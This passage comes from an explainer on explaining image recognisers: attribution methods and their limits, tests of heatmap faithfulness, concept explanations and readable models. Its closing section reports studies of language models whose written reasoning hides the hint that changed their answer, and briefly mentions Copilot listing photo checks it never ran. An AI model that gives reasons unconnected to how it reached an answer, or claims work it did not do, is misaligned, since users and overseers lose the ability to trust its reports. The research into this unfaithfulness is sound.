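
The photograph's score is 2. The slope for the water is 1 + x₂ and the slope for the cars is x₁. Along the blend from the baseline (0, 0) to the photograph, these slopes average 1.5 and 0.5, so the water gets 1.5 and the cars get 0.5. The Shapley values, which average what each part adds over the two orders of revealing them, are the same. Revealing the water first adds 1 and the cars then add 1, whereas revealing the cars first adds nothing and the water then adds 2.

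The baseline (1, 0) is a picture that shows the water but not the cars. The water's difference from this baseline is zero, so it gets no credit. The cars get 1, the whole rise from 1 to 2.

Both calculations are correct because they explain different increases in the score. But an editor who saw only the heatmaps would conclude from one that the water mattered three times as much as the cars and from the other that the water did not matter. Painting out the water would in fact reduce the score from 2 to 0.

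| Method | F: water, cars | G: water, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the photograph | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Drop in score when one part is missing | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| LIME, with all four pictures counted equally | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

With the usual black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, because the method multiplies by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. If a recogniser identified a country from the black characters on a car's number plate, the heatmap could highlight the plate's white background but never the characters.

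Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content. A black image meets that description, but they acknowledged that an image of random noise does too.

SHAP users face the same choice when they decide how to hide part of a picture. Enouen and Liu distinguish three options for hiding, say, the cars: a fixed value, such as a grey patch; values taken from other examples regardless of the rest of the picture, such as a patch from an unrelated beach photograph; and values that are likely given the rest of the picture, such as a plausible continuation of the flooded street. The grey patch and the beach patch produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the recogniser may respond to them erratically.

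Plausible replacements cause a different problem, because they can give credit to things the recogniser ignores. Suppose a recogniser ignores cars, but half-submerged cars almost always appear with water. Revealing the cars makes water more likely in the hidden part, which raises the expected score, so the cars get credit. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, concluded that remedies for such mathematical problems introduce further complications. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes new definitions of v(S) with stronger guarantees. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), an invited talk, presented a corrected method called nuSHAP.

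### What the axioms guarantee

In this field, an axiom is a property that researchers think every attribution method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they could not find a test that could distinguish a faulty heatmap from a faulty model. If the heatmap for a butterfly highlights the leaf beneath it, the method may have failed, or the network may really use the leaf. Blanking out the leaf would not show which is true, because the network's score for "butterfly" might fall only because the altered picture looks unnatural.

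| Axiom | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's | How to divide that total |
| Sensitivity | If the photograph and the baseline differ in one part and have different scores, that part gets a non-zero attribution; a part that can never affect the score gets zero | Whether a part with a zero attribution affects the score |
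| Symmetry | Two parts with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions | How to treat parts with unequal values |
| Linearity | If a score is a weighted sum of two models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | How to divide either model's score |

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with a score equivalent to min(1, x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The score rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which is also common, violates completeness. For the score G, it gives attributions of 2 and 1, which total 3, although the score rose by only 2.

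Linearity is useful when a system combines several models' outputs in a weighted sum. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that each input's attribution for the combined output is then the same weighted sum of its attributions for the separate models.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single route from the baseline to the photograph, only integrated gradients satisfy symmetry. The axioms do not single out one method, because Shapley values, which average over many routes, satisfy them too. For the score min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value, while Shapley values split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. The researchers called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

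Completeness can also fail in practice. For the same score at (1, 1), the straight route runs along a crease in the function where no gradient exists, so the formula gives no definite answer. Attributions can also miss the total when software takes too few steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to check that they add up to it.

Even a method that satisfies every axiom can give identical heatmaps for recognisers that work differently. If the flood score is changed to x₁x₂, the recogniser needs both water and cars. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, computed from the baseline (0, 0), still give 0.5 to each part, as they did when either part was enough. An editor therefore couldn't tell from the heatmap whether cropping out the cars would leave the "flood" label at full confidence, as in the first recogniser, or reduce the score to zero, as in the second.

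### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They considered a user who has only the attributions and wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether brightening one part of a photograph would raise or lower the score.

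The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and, when the model is smooth enough, integrated gradients. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the table above. It means that when a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The first assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black picture normally does. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but a family containing only linear models does not.

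Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions is reliably better than guessing. If a rule has to decide between "rising" and "falling", then by the theorem its lowest success rate on any rising model and its lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1. A coin toss already achieves this total, with 0.5 on each.

Two small models with a single feature, the brightness of one patch, are enough to show the idea of the proof. The patch has brightness 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and the user asks about brightness between 0.4 and 0.6.

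- In model A the score equals the brightness. It is 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the photograph, and it rises as the patch gets brighter.
- In model B the score climbs from 0 at the baseline to 0.6 at brightness 0.4, then falls through 0.5 at the photograph to 0.4 at brightness 0.6.

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the photograph's score minus the baseline's. That difference is 0.5 for both models, although brightening the patch raises the score in A and lowers it in B. A rule that predicts the direction of this effect from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

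Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this construction always works. They keep the model's behaviour near the photograph fixed and change the function farther away until the attribution reaches whatever value they choose. Linearity lets them extend the argument to many features by building a suitable function for each one and adding the functions together.

Strengthening a feature with a positive attribution therefore does not always raise the score, and a feature with zero attribution can still matter. The plain gradient is a better guide to the effect of small enough changes, since it is 1 in model A and −1 in model B, but it has no such guarantee for larger changes.

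The theorem concerns worst cases, and ordinary models might cause no trouble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the true slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases.

### Asking a narrower question

To get around these limits, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. To check for the reliance on orange jackets described earlier, a technician can recolour the jackets and see whether the model's output changes, without computing a heatmap.

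They also calculated how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the score can change by at most L times the change in a feature. The user tries n random values within a distance δ and wants to detect any response of at least ε. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92 percent chance of detection for one feature. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, perhaps those of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. The guarantee also requires knowing L, and someone outside the company that built the recogniser rarely would.

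### Replies and extensions

Enouen and Liu replied that such tests use SHAP for something it isn't meant to measure. A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes at one point, while the tests are about how the score changes around that point. Computing SHAP at several points can reveal the direction of that change. For brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in model A, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in model B. This does not contradict the theorem, because it amounts to running the model repeatedly.

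They think SHAP's real weakness is how it handles interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so users cannot recover the interaction from the result. They proved that users can answer every question about a family of models from SHAP's results only if the family contains no interactions.

They also derived a practical check from this, using an additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the results. If an additive model trained on the same data is as accurate as the neural network, users can generally trust SHAP there. In their experiment on identifying birds in photographs, the additive model was far less accurate, which is a reason to distrust SHAP heatmaps for such pictures. If the additive model does match the network, a newsroom could use it instead, since people can read its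 reasons directly. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a commentary, complained more generally that researchers can guarantee explanations mainly in simple settings where nobody needs them.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because someone could change the slope in a tiny region around the input without affecting the other predictions. They become informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Similarly, SHAP is informative for decision trees if their depth is limited, but not otherwise.

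Collecting more explanations does not help as long as their number is finite, because a sufficiently complex model can still behave in any way between the points explained. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP remains uninformative even for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, the kind of structure that suits SHAP best. Enouen and Liu reached a more favourable result for models without interactions because they assumed the user has the SHAP value for every possible setting of each feature. The proofs in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* cover tabular data and have not yet been extended to other kinds of input, such as text.

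One practical response is to tell people when an explanation holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, designed a card for someone refused a loan by a computer. It advises the applicant to save 100 marks, but adds that this advice holds only if they do not open a current account. It also warns that changing jobs might alter the decision. The provider has to work out these limits in advance so that the applicant does not have to guess them.

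*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features together. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show that when developers retrain a model, two equally accurate versions may rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, so no fixed ranking of the pair can be faithful to both. They verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematics, and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets.

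Averaging over 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, according to Caraker and colleagues, but features with equal roles then tie. Heatmaps could well be unstable in the same way, because neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated. Averaging them would have another drawback for a picture desk, because the result would describe a group of similar recognisers rather than the one that labelled the photograph.

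### From theorems to trained recognisers

A theorem shows that a heatmap method's completeness is not enough to justify the claim "this patch is red, so brightening it would raise the score" for neural networks in general. But the proof only establishes that misleading models exist, and training might seldom produce one. Only tests on a particular flood recogniser can show how often the claim is wrong for that recogniser.

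Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests of this kind on eight data sets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the three image sets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs), the plain gradient and LIME were no better. However, these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and covered only the effect of changing that one pixel. A picture editor is more likely to want to know whether the heatmap has highlighted the right object, and testing that requires altering whole regions of a picture.

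## Experiments that test explanations against the image model

Researchers can test whether a heatmap matches what an image recogniser does by scrambling the network's weights, training the network on pictures that contain a known shortcut, or deleting the parts of a picture that the heatmap highlights. They then check whether the heatmap and the recogniser respond as they should if the explanation is faithful. These experiments don't test whether people understand the explanation.

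### Scrambling the weights

Everything an image recogniser has learned is in its weights. If engineers replace the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise what an image shows, so a heatmap that correctly showed which parts of the image led to its answer should look quite different.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they randomised the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a shirt might be labelled "boot", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. That network did no better than guessing on new pictures, so its heatmaps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct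 labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Scrambling the weights barely altered their heatmaps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A picture editor would probably have found those heatmaps convincing, since they trace the object neatly.

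Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, but scrambling the top layers alone destroyed the pattern of positive and negative scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, studied the step in such methods that multiplies by the input. This step copies the picture's structure into the heatmap, whatever the model's weights are.

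### The dispute over the scrambling test

A sound method can produce much the same heatmap after the network is scrambled. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a faithful heatmap might highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which they knew what the heatmap should show. In one, they placed two pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from a chosen group of five labels. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient also passed, and the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

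Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in how researchers compare the heatmaps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two heatmaps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2c + k) / (a + b + k)

Here a and b are the variances of the two heatmaps within the patch, c is their covariance (how far they vary together), and k is a small constant. Suppose a and b are both 1 and k is 0.01. Identical heatmaps have a covariance of 1, so the factor is 1. Heatmaps with a covariance of 0.5 get about 0.5, and two patches of unrelated noise get about 0.005. Researchers took low similarity as a sign that a method depends on the weights, so pure noise would score almost as well as possible. Gradients in neural networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did so well.

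Scrambling the layers from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether or not it has been scrambled. A faithful heatmap must therefore be blank over the lake both before and after the scrambling, and that similarity counts against it in the test.

Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly when they scrambled the model's weights, but clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when they hid the highlighted regions of a picture. LRP starts from the label's score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

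*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs. One averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture before comparing them, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. The averaging reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounted for a small part of the differences. The other repair scrambles every layer and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes, instead of comparing heatmaps, on the reasoning that a random network contains nothing orderly to explain.

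Researchers still ran the scrambling test in 2026, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, describes Adebayo and colleagues' checks as necessary but not sufficient, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) ran the test without the structural similarity index because of Binder's findings. The result can depend entirely on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared one method's heatmaps for 28 pictures before and after completely scrambling the model's weights. The cosine similarity between the two sets of heatmaps was 0.963, close to the maximum of 1, which suggests that the weights hardly mattered. But the rank correlation, which compares how the patches rank by importance, was −0.163, and the top tenth of patches overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

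The critics accept that a heatmap unrelated to a model's weights cannot explain that model. They object to using the test to rank methods or to reject one outright, and their argument is stronger because a method that produces noise can rank first.

### Planting a known shortcut

A shortcut is something that happens to accompany a label in the training pictures, such as the orange jackets in the earlier flood example. The best-known case arose by accident in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers used to compare image recognisers. About one in five of its horse photographs had a source tag in the corner. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the tag was a copyright watermark that organisers and competitors had overlooked for years.

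*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed that one image recogniser relied on a tag in the lower left corner of some horse pictures. The recogniser was a Fisher vector model, an older type that is not a neural network, and its accuracy was excellent. When the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to some of these pictures, the heatmaps highlighted that corner instead of the horse. They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

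The neural network tested on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and removing the watermark barely affected its output. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance for the watermark in a different network. Not every model trained on data that contains a shortcut will therefore use it.

People can also miss shortcuts when they inspect heatmaps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through their network's heatmaps for all 20 labels without noticing anything wrong with "aeroplane". They then used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups with similar patterns, and one group highlighted the borders of the pictures. The network needed square pictures, so software had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

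Researchers have used cases like these to test explanations. They add a shortcut to the training pictures, or reuse a known one, and check whether the explanation reveals it. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reused the horse watermarks with a model that learns to flag unusual pictures, and the model's heatmaps highlighted the watermarks. The model also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences, which the researchers had not added.

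The test can mislead if the model ignores the planted shortcut. Suppose a researcher adds a small logo to every flood picture, but the model learns to rely on the water instead. A heatmap that leaves out the logo would then be correct, but the researcher would mark it as a failure. To prevent this, the researcher must first remove the logo from some pictures and check that the model's label changes.

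A heatmap that exposes a logo may still fail to expose other shortcuts. The logo occupies one corner, and the researcher knows where to look, whereas a real shortcut might be a type of lighting that covers the whole picture. Some shortcuts also share a location with the features the recogniser is supposed to use. If a network guesses people's ages partly from their gender, the heatmap will highlight the face, as it would for a network that uses only wrinkles.

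### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

In a deletion test, software removes patches of a picture, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and records the label's score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Suppose a flood photograph has four patches and a score of 0.9. Following one heatmap's order might reduce the score to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. Following another's might give 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of about 0.48, which is a worse result. An insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the most important parts first, so a good heatmap makes the score rise quickly.

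The score may also fall only because a picture with holes looks unnatural. Binder and colleagues filled the holes with a blurred copy of the photograph to reduce this effect, but a blurred patch is still unusual. Deleting a part can also understate its importance when another part can stand in for it, as with the water and the cars in the earlier example.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the remove-and-retrain test, which deals with the unfamiliar pictures differently. Researchers delete the highlighted pixels from the training pictures and train a new network on what remains. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. But the heatmaps came from the original network. If that network relied on orange jackets, the new one might learn to use water and be just as accurate,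 even though the heatmaps were right about the original.

Developers can now train an explanation method to do well on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a small network that produces heatmaps from a recogniser's internal activity and is trained directly to improve the insertion and deletion results. A good deletion score is weaker evidence when the method has been trained to achieve it. The method also passed the scrambling test, with a similarity of only 0.051, which is more informative because scrambling is a different kind of experiment.

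### Heatmaps for vision transformers

Most early tests used convolutional networks, the type Grad-CAM was designed for. Many newer image recognisers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and repeatedly combine information from different patches, including distant ones. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) examined whether the earlier results still hold. They ran 13 heatmap methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 pictures.

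Methods that did well on one network often did badly on another. The researchers ranked the methods by how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, then compared the rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the transformers.

The table gives results for Grad-CAM and for VarGrad, which records how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of a picture. The last two columns use a stricter measure, the share of the heatmap's intensity that falls within the object's exact outline.

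| Network | Grad-CAM: brightest pixel in the box | Grad-CAM: intensity on the object | VarGrad: intensity on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (original transformer design) | 93% | 56% | 40% |
| Swin-B (transformer with local windows) | 100% | 51% | 39% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (simplified attention) | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Random heatmap | 61% | 18% | 18% |

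Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B came from an easy test. The boxes covered 59 percent of the picture on average, so a pixel chosen at random would usually fall inside one. By the stricter measure, none of the methods tested placed more than 60 percent of its intensity on the object, on any network.

These figures measure whether the heatmap highlights the object, so a heatmap that faithfully highlighted the orange jackets would score badly. Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by hiding random sets of pixels and comparing the change in the score with the heatmap's values, but the methods got similar results. They used only 20 random sets per picture, so a test with more sets might show clearer differences. The networks also ranged in size from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between them comes from their design. *Scaling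 Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models do not consistently produce better heatmaps. A newsroom that changes its image recogniser should therefore test its heatmap tool again.

### Explaining with concepts

A heatmap can show that a network used the water in the lower half of a photograph, but not whether it used the water's colour, texture or reflections. Concept explanations are meant to distinguish between such features. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that measures how a label depends on a concept the user chooses.

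To test whether "zebra" depends on stripes, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of the original experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The software runs both sets through the network and records the activity in one layer as a long list of numbers for each picture. It then finds a flat boundary that separates the two sets. The concept vector v points at right angles to that boundary, towards the striped pictures.

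The next step measures how the "zebra" score would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction:

S = g · v

In this formula, g lists the slopes of the score with respect to each number in the layer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a layer with two numbers, slopes of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6) would give S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The positive result means more "stripes" would raise the score for this picture. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is above zero, so 80 such pictures out of 100 would give 0.8.

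Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. They found that, on two widely used networks, red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled".

The TCAV score counts how often a concept's effect is positive and ignores the size of the effect, so a high score does not mean that the concept matters much. The example pictures may also contain more than the user intended. If every picture of an orange jacket also shows a person, the vector may partly represent people. The user also has to think of the concept first, and few people would have tested "aeroplane" for blue padding.

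Sparse dictionaries avoid that last problem by finding concepts without labels. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns thousands of patterns and rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of just a few of them:

x ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

In this formula x is the layer's activity, each v is a learned pattern, and each u measures how strongly that pattern is present. Nearly all the u's are zero. Researchers look at the pictures that activate a pattern most strongly and decide what it represents, such as wheels or helmets. Software can also suggest names, with mixed success. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) matched patterns to common English words and got "balls" and "jerseys", but also "flexible" for a pattern that responded to limbs.

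The sum only approximates the layer's activity. If the dictionary is used only as a post hoc explanation, the network may still use information that the sum leaves out.

### Building a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that post hoc explanation is the wrong aim when a decision can seriously harm someone. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it usually cannot tell which. She recommends that developers build a model people can read, and use an opaque one only if no readable model performs as well.

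Rudin also rejected the idea that a readable model must be less accurate, a trade-off that Gunning and Aha had drawn. On tables of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. Developers who can read a model can also find and correct mistakes in their data, which may make the final system more accurate.

Photographs are harder, because readers can't interpret a single pixel. The partly readable flood recogniser described earlier is a concept bottleneck model, which calculates the label only from the scores of concepts that people have named. An editor who sees that the "submerged vehicle" is really a boat can set that score to zero and recalculate the label. A prototype network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, and its explanation identifies which parts resemble each other.

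Both designs were somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks in early tests. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 and tested them on photographs of 200 bird species. Their best version was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with a little over 82 percent for an ordinary network. Chen, Rudin and colleagues reported in 2019 that their prototype network lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on the same birds, depending on the network they adapted. Such losses might be acceptable for sorting an archive, where a person can correct the labels.

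A more serious objection is that a concept score may carry hidden information. Suppose the "standing water" score is 0.80 for flood pictures without orange jackets and 0.89 for those with them. Both scores look like a confident "yes", but the later formula can use the difference. Prototype networks have a related weakness, because two patches the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had found explanations from both kinds of model unfaithful. Rudin's argument therefore applies fully only when people can also check how the model obtains its concepts.

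### B-cos networks and FaCT

B-cos networks change the arithmetic inside the network so that it yields an exact account of each score. A unit in such a network has a list of weights w, scaled to length 1, and computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The cosine is 1 when the input x points in the same direction as the weights and 0 when it is at right angles to them. With B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), w · x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The input (3, 0) has the same w · x but a cosine of 1, so the output is 3. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

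The unit adds no constant, so its output is always a set of weights multiplied by the input. In the example, those effective weights are (0.6, 0). The same holds for a stack of layers, so the software can calculate a contribution for each pixel, and these contributions add up exactly to the label's score. The effective weights depend on the picture, so the contributions account for this photograph's score but do not directly predict the score after someone crops it.

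FaCT, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues published in October 2025, combines a B-cos network with a sparse dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. The network passes only the dictionary's reconstruction to its later layers, so nothing can bypass the concepts. Each label's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activity is the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3 percent of the "school bus" score.

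On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects and animals, adding the dictionary reduced accuracy by less than 3 percent for every network tested. The comparison is with the same B-cos networks without it, so it leaves out any accuracy lost by choosing a B-cos network.

The researchers tested FaCT's concept contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. Scores fell faster when the order came from these contributions than when it came from earlier ways of estimating importance. At one layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy fall sharply, because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. The researchers repeated the test without deleting those concepts, and FaCT still did better.

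The concepts can also help explain errors. When the model labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", the heatmaps for the two labels did little to show why. The concept scores showed that the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs contributed to both labels. Thirty-eight volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as easier to interpret than the B-cos network's own internal channels, although the researchers did not ask them to predict the model's output.

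### Explanations in words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes in words what a recogniser responds to, without needing any of its training pictures. A language model fills the gaps in a short sentence, and an image generator turns the sentence into a picture. The software adjusts the choice of words until the recogniser gives the picture a high score for the label under study. It then generates 50 such pictures, captions them with a model that takes images as input, and uses another copy of that model to write a report from the captions.

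The researchers tested this with a planted shortcut that would be hard to see in a heatmap. They trained recognisers to separate faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those aged 50 to 59. One training set was balanced by gender, while the other had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. In a study, 100 participants who knew about the skew rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. The reports also closely resembled those the same software wrote from the real training pictures, with an average similarity of 0.90. Neither result shows that the recogniser used gender, since a report could be right about the training data but still misdescribe the model.

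Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's reports by adding the most prominent visual clue from each one to the image generator's prompt. The recogniser's scores rose, which is evidence that the reports describe the model. For the label "dog sled", DEXTER's pictures suggested that none of one network's five most active internal features represented a sled.

DEXTER also helped to repair a recogniser. Ordinary training on celebrity photographs produced a model that identified blonde hair correctly 95 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time for the group it handled worst. The collection contained few blond men. DEXTER's words helped to identify the neglected pictures, and retraining with more attention to them raised accuracy for the worst group to 91 percent, while overall accuracy fell to 92 percent. A method that needed the training data had already reached 90 percent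 for the worst group, so DEXTER's main advantage is that it can find the problem without that data.

DEXTER needs access to the recogniser's weights and takes about ten minutes per label. It explains a label in general, not an individual photograph, and can find only what the image generator can draw.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses line drawings to explain the labels given to single photographs. The system combines a concept bottleneck with CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, and might explain the label "surprised" by sketching raised eyebrows and an open mouth. In the researchers' studies, people interpreted the sketches faster than heatmaps. But the drawing passes through software that plays no part in the original prediction, and the researchers describe the drawing as a rationalisation, not an account of the model's mechanism.

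## Experiments on the reasons models write for their own answers

Most people who get an explanation from an AI system now get one the system wrote itself. A self-explanation is the reason a model writes when someone asks why it gave an answer, and a chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. A model generates both the same way as any other text, so neither is guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

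A chain of thought can at least influence the answer, because the model uses it as input when it writes the answer. A self-explanation can't, because the model writes it afterwards. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the model also writes it without any information about how the earlier prediction came about. Copilot's list of photo checks that it had never run, described earlier, is an extreme example of such an explanation.

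Companies differ in how much of the chain of thought they let users see. As of May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models gave outside developers only summaries of it. Anthropic's models could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and some of the newest returned nothing by default. A summary is also generated text and can add errors of its own. The reasoning is also easy to believe. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares it to what a tutor might say to a student.

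### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers add a clue to a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and look for any mention of it in the reasoning. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question about tax law in all ten runs. The researchers add a line stating that a Stanford professor favours C, and the model answers C in nine runs out of ten. Two of those nine chains of thought mention the professor, and the other seven contain only arguments for C based on the tax rules. The disclosure rate is 2 out of 9, or 22 percent. A reader of one of the seven would see a competent legal argument and no sign that the professor's opinion had changed the answer.

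Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the options in the prompt's sample questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for the new question and wrote detailed arguments for it, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent and that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that the reasoning stays roughly the same from case to case while the answer changes with the biasing feature, so the answer cannot depend on the reasoning alone.

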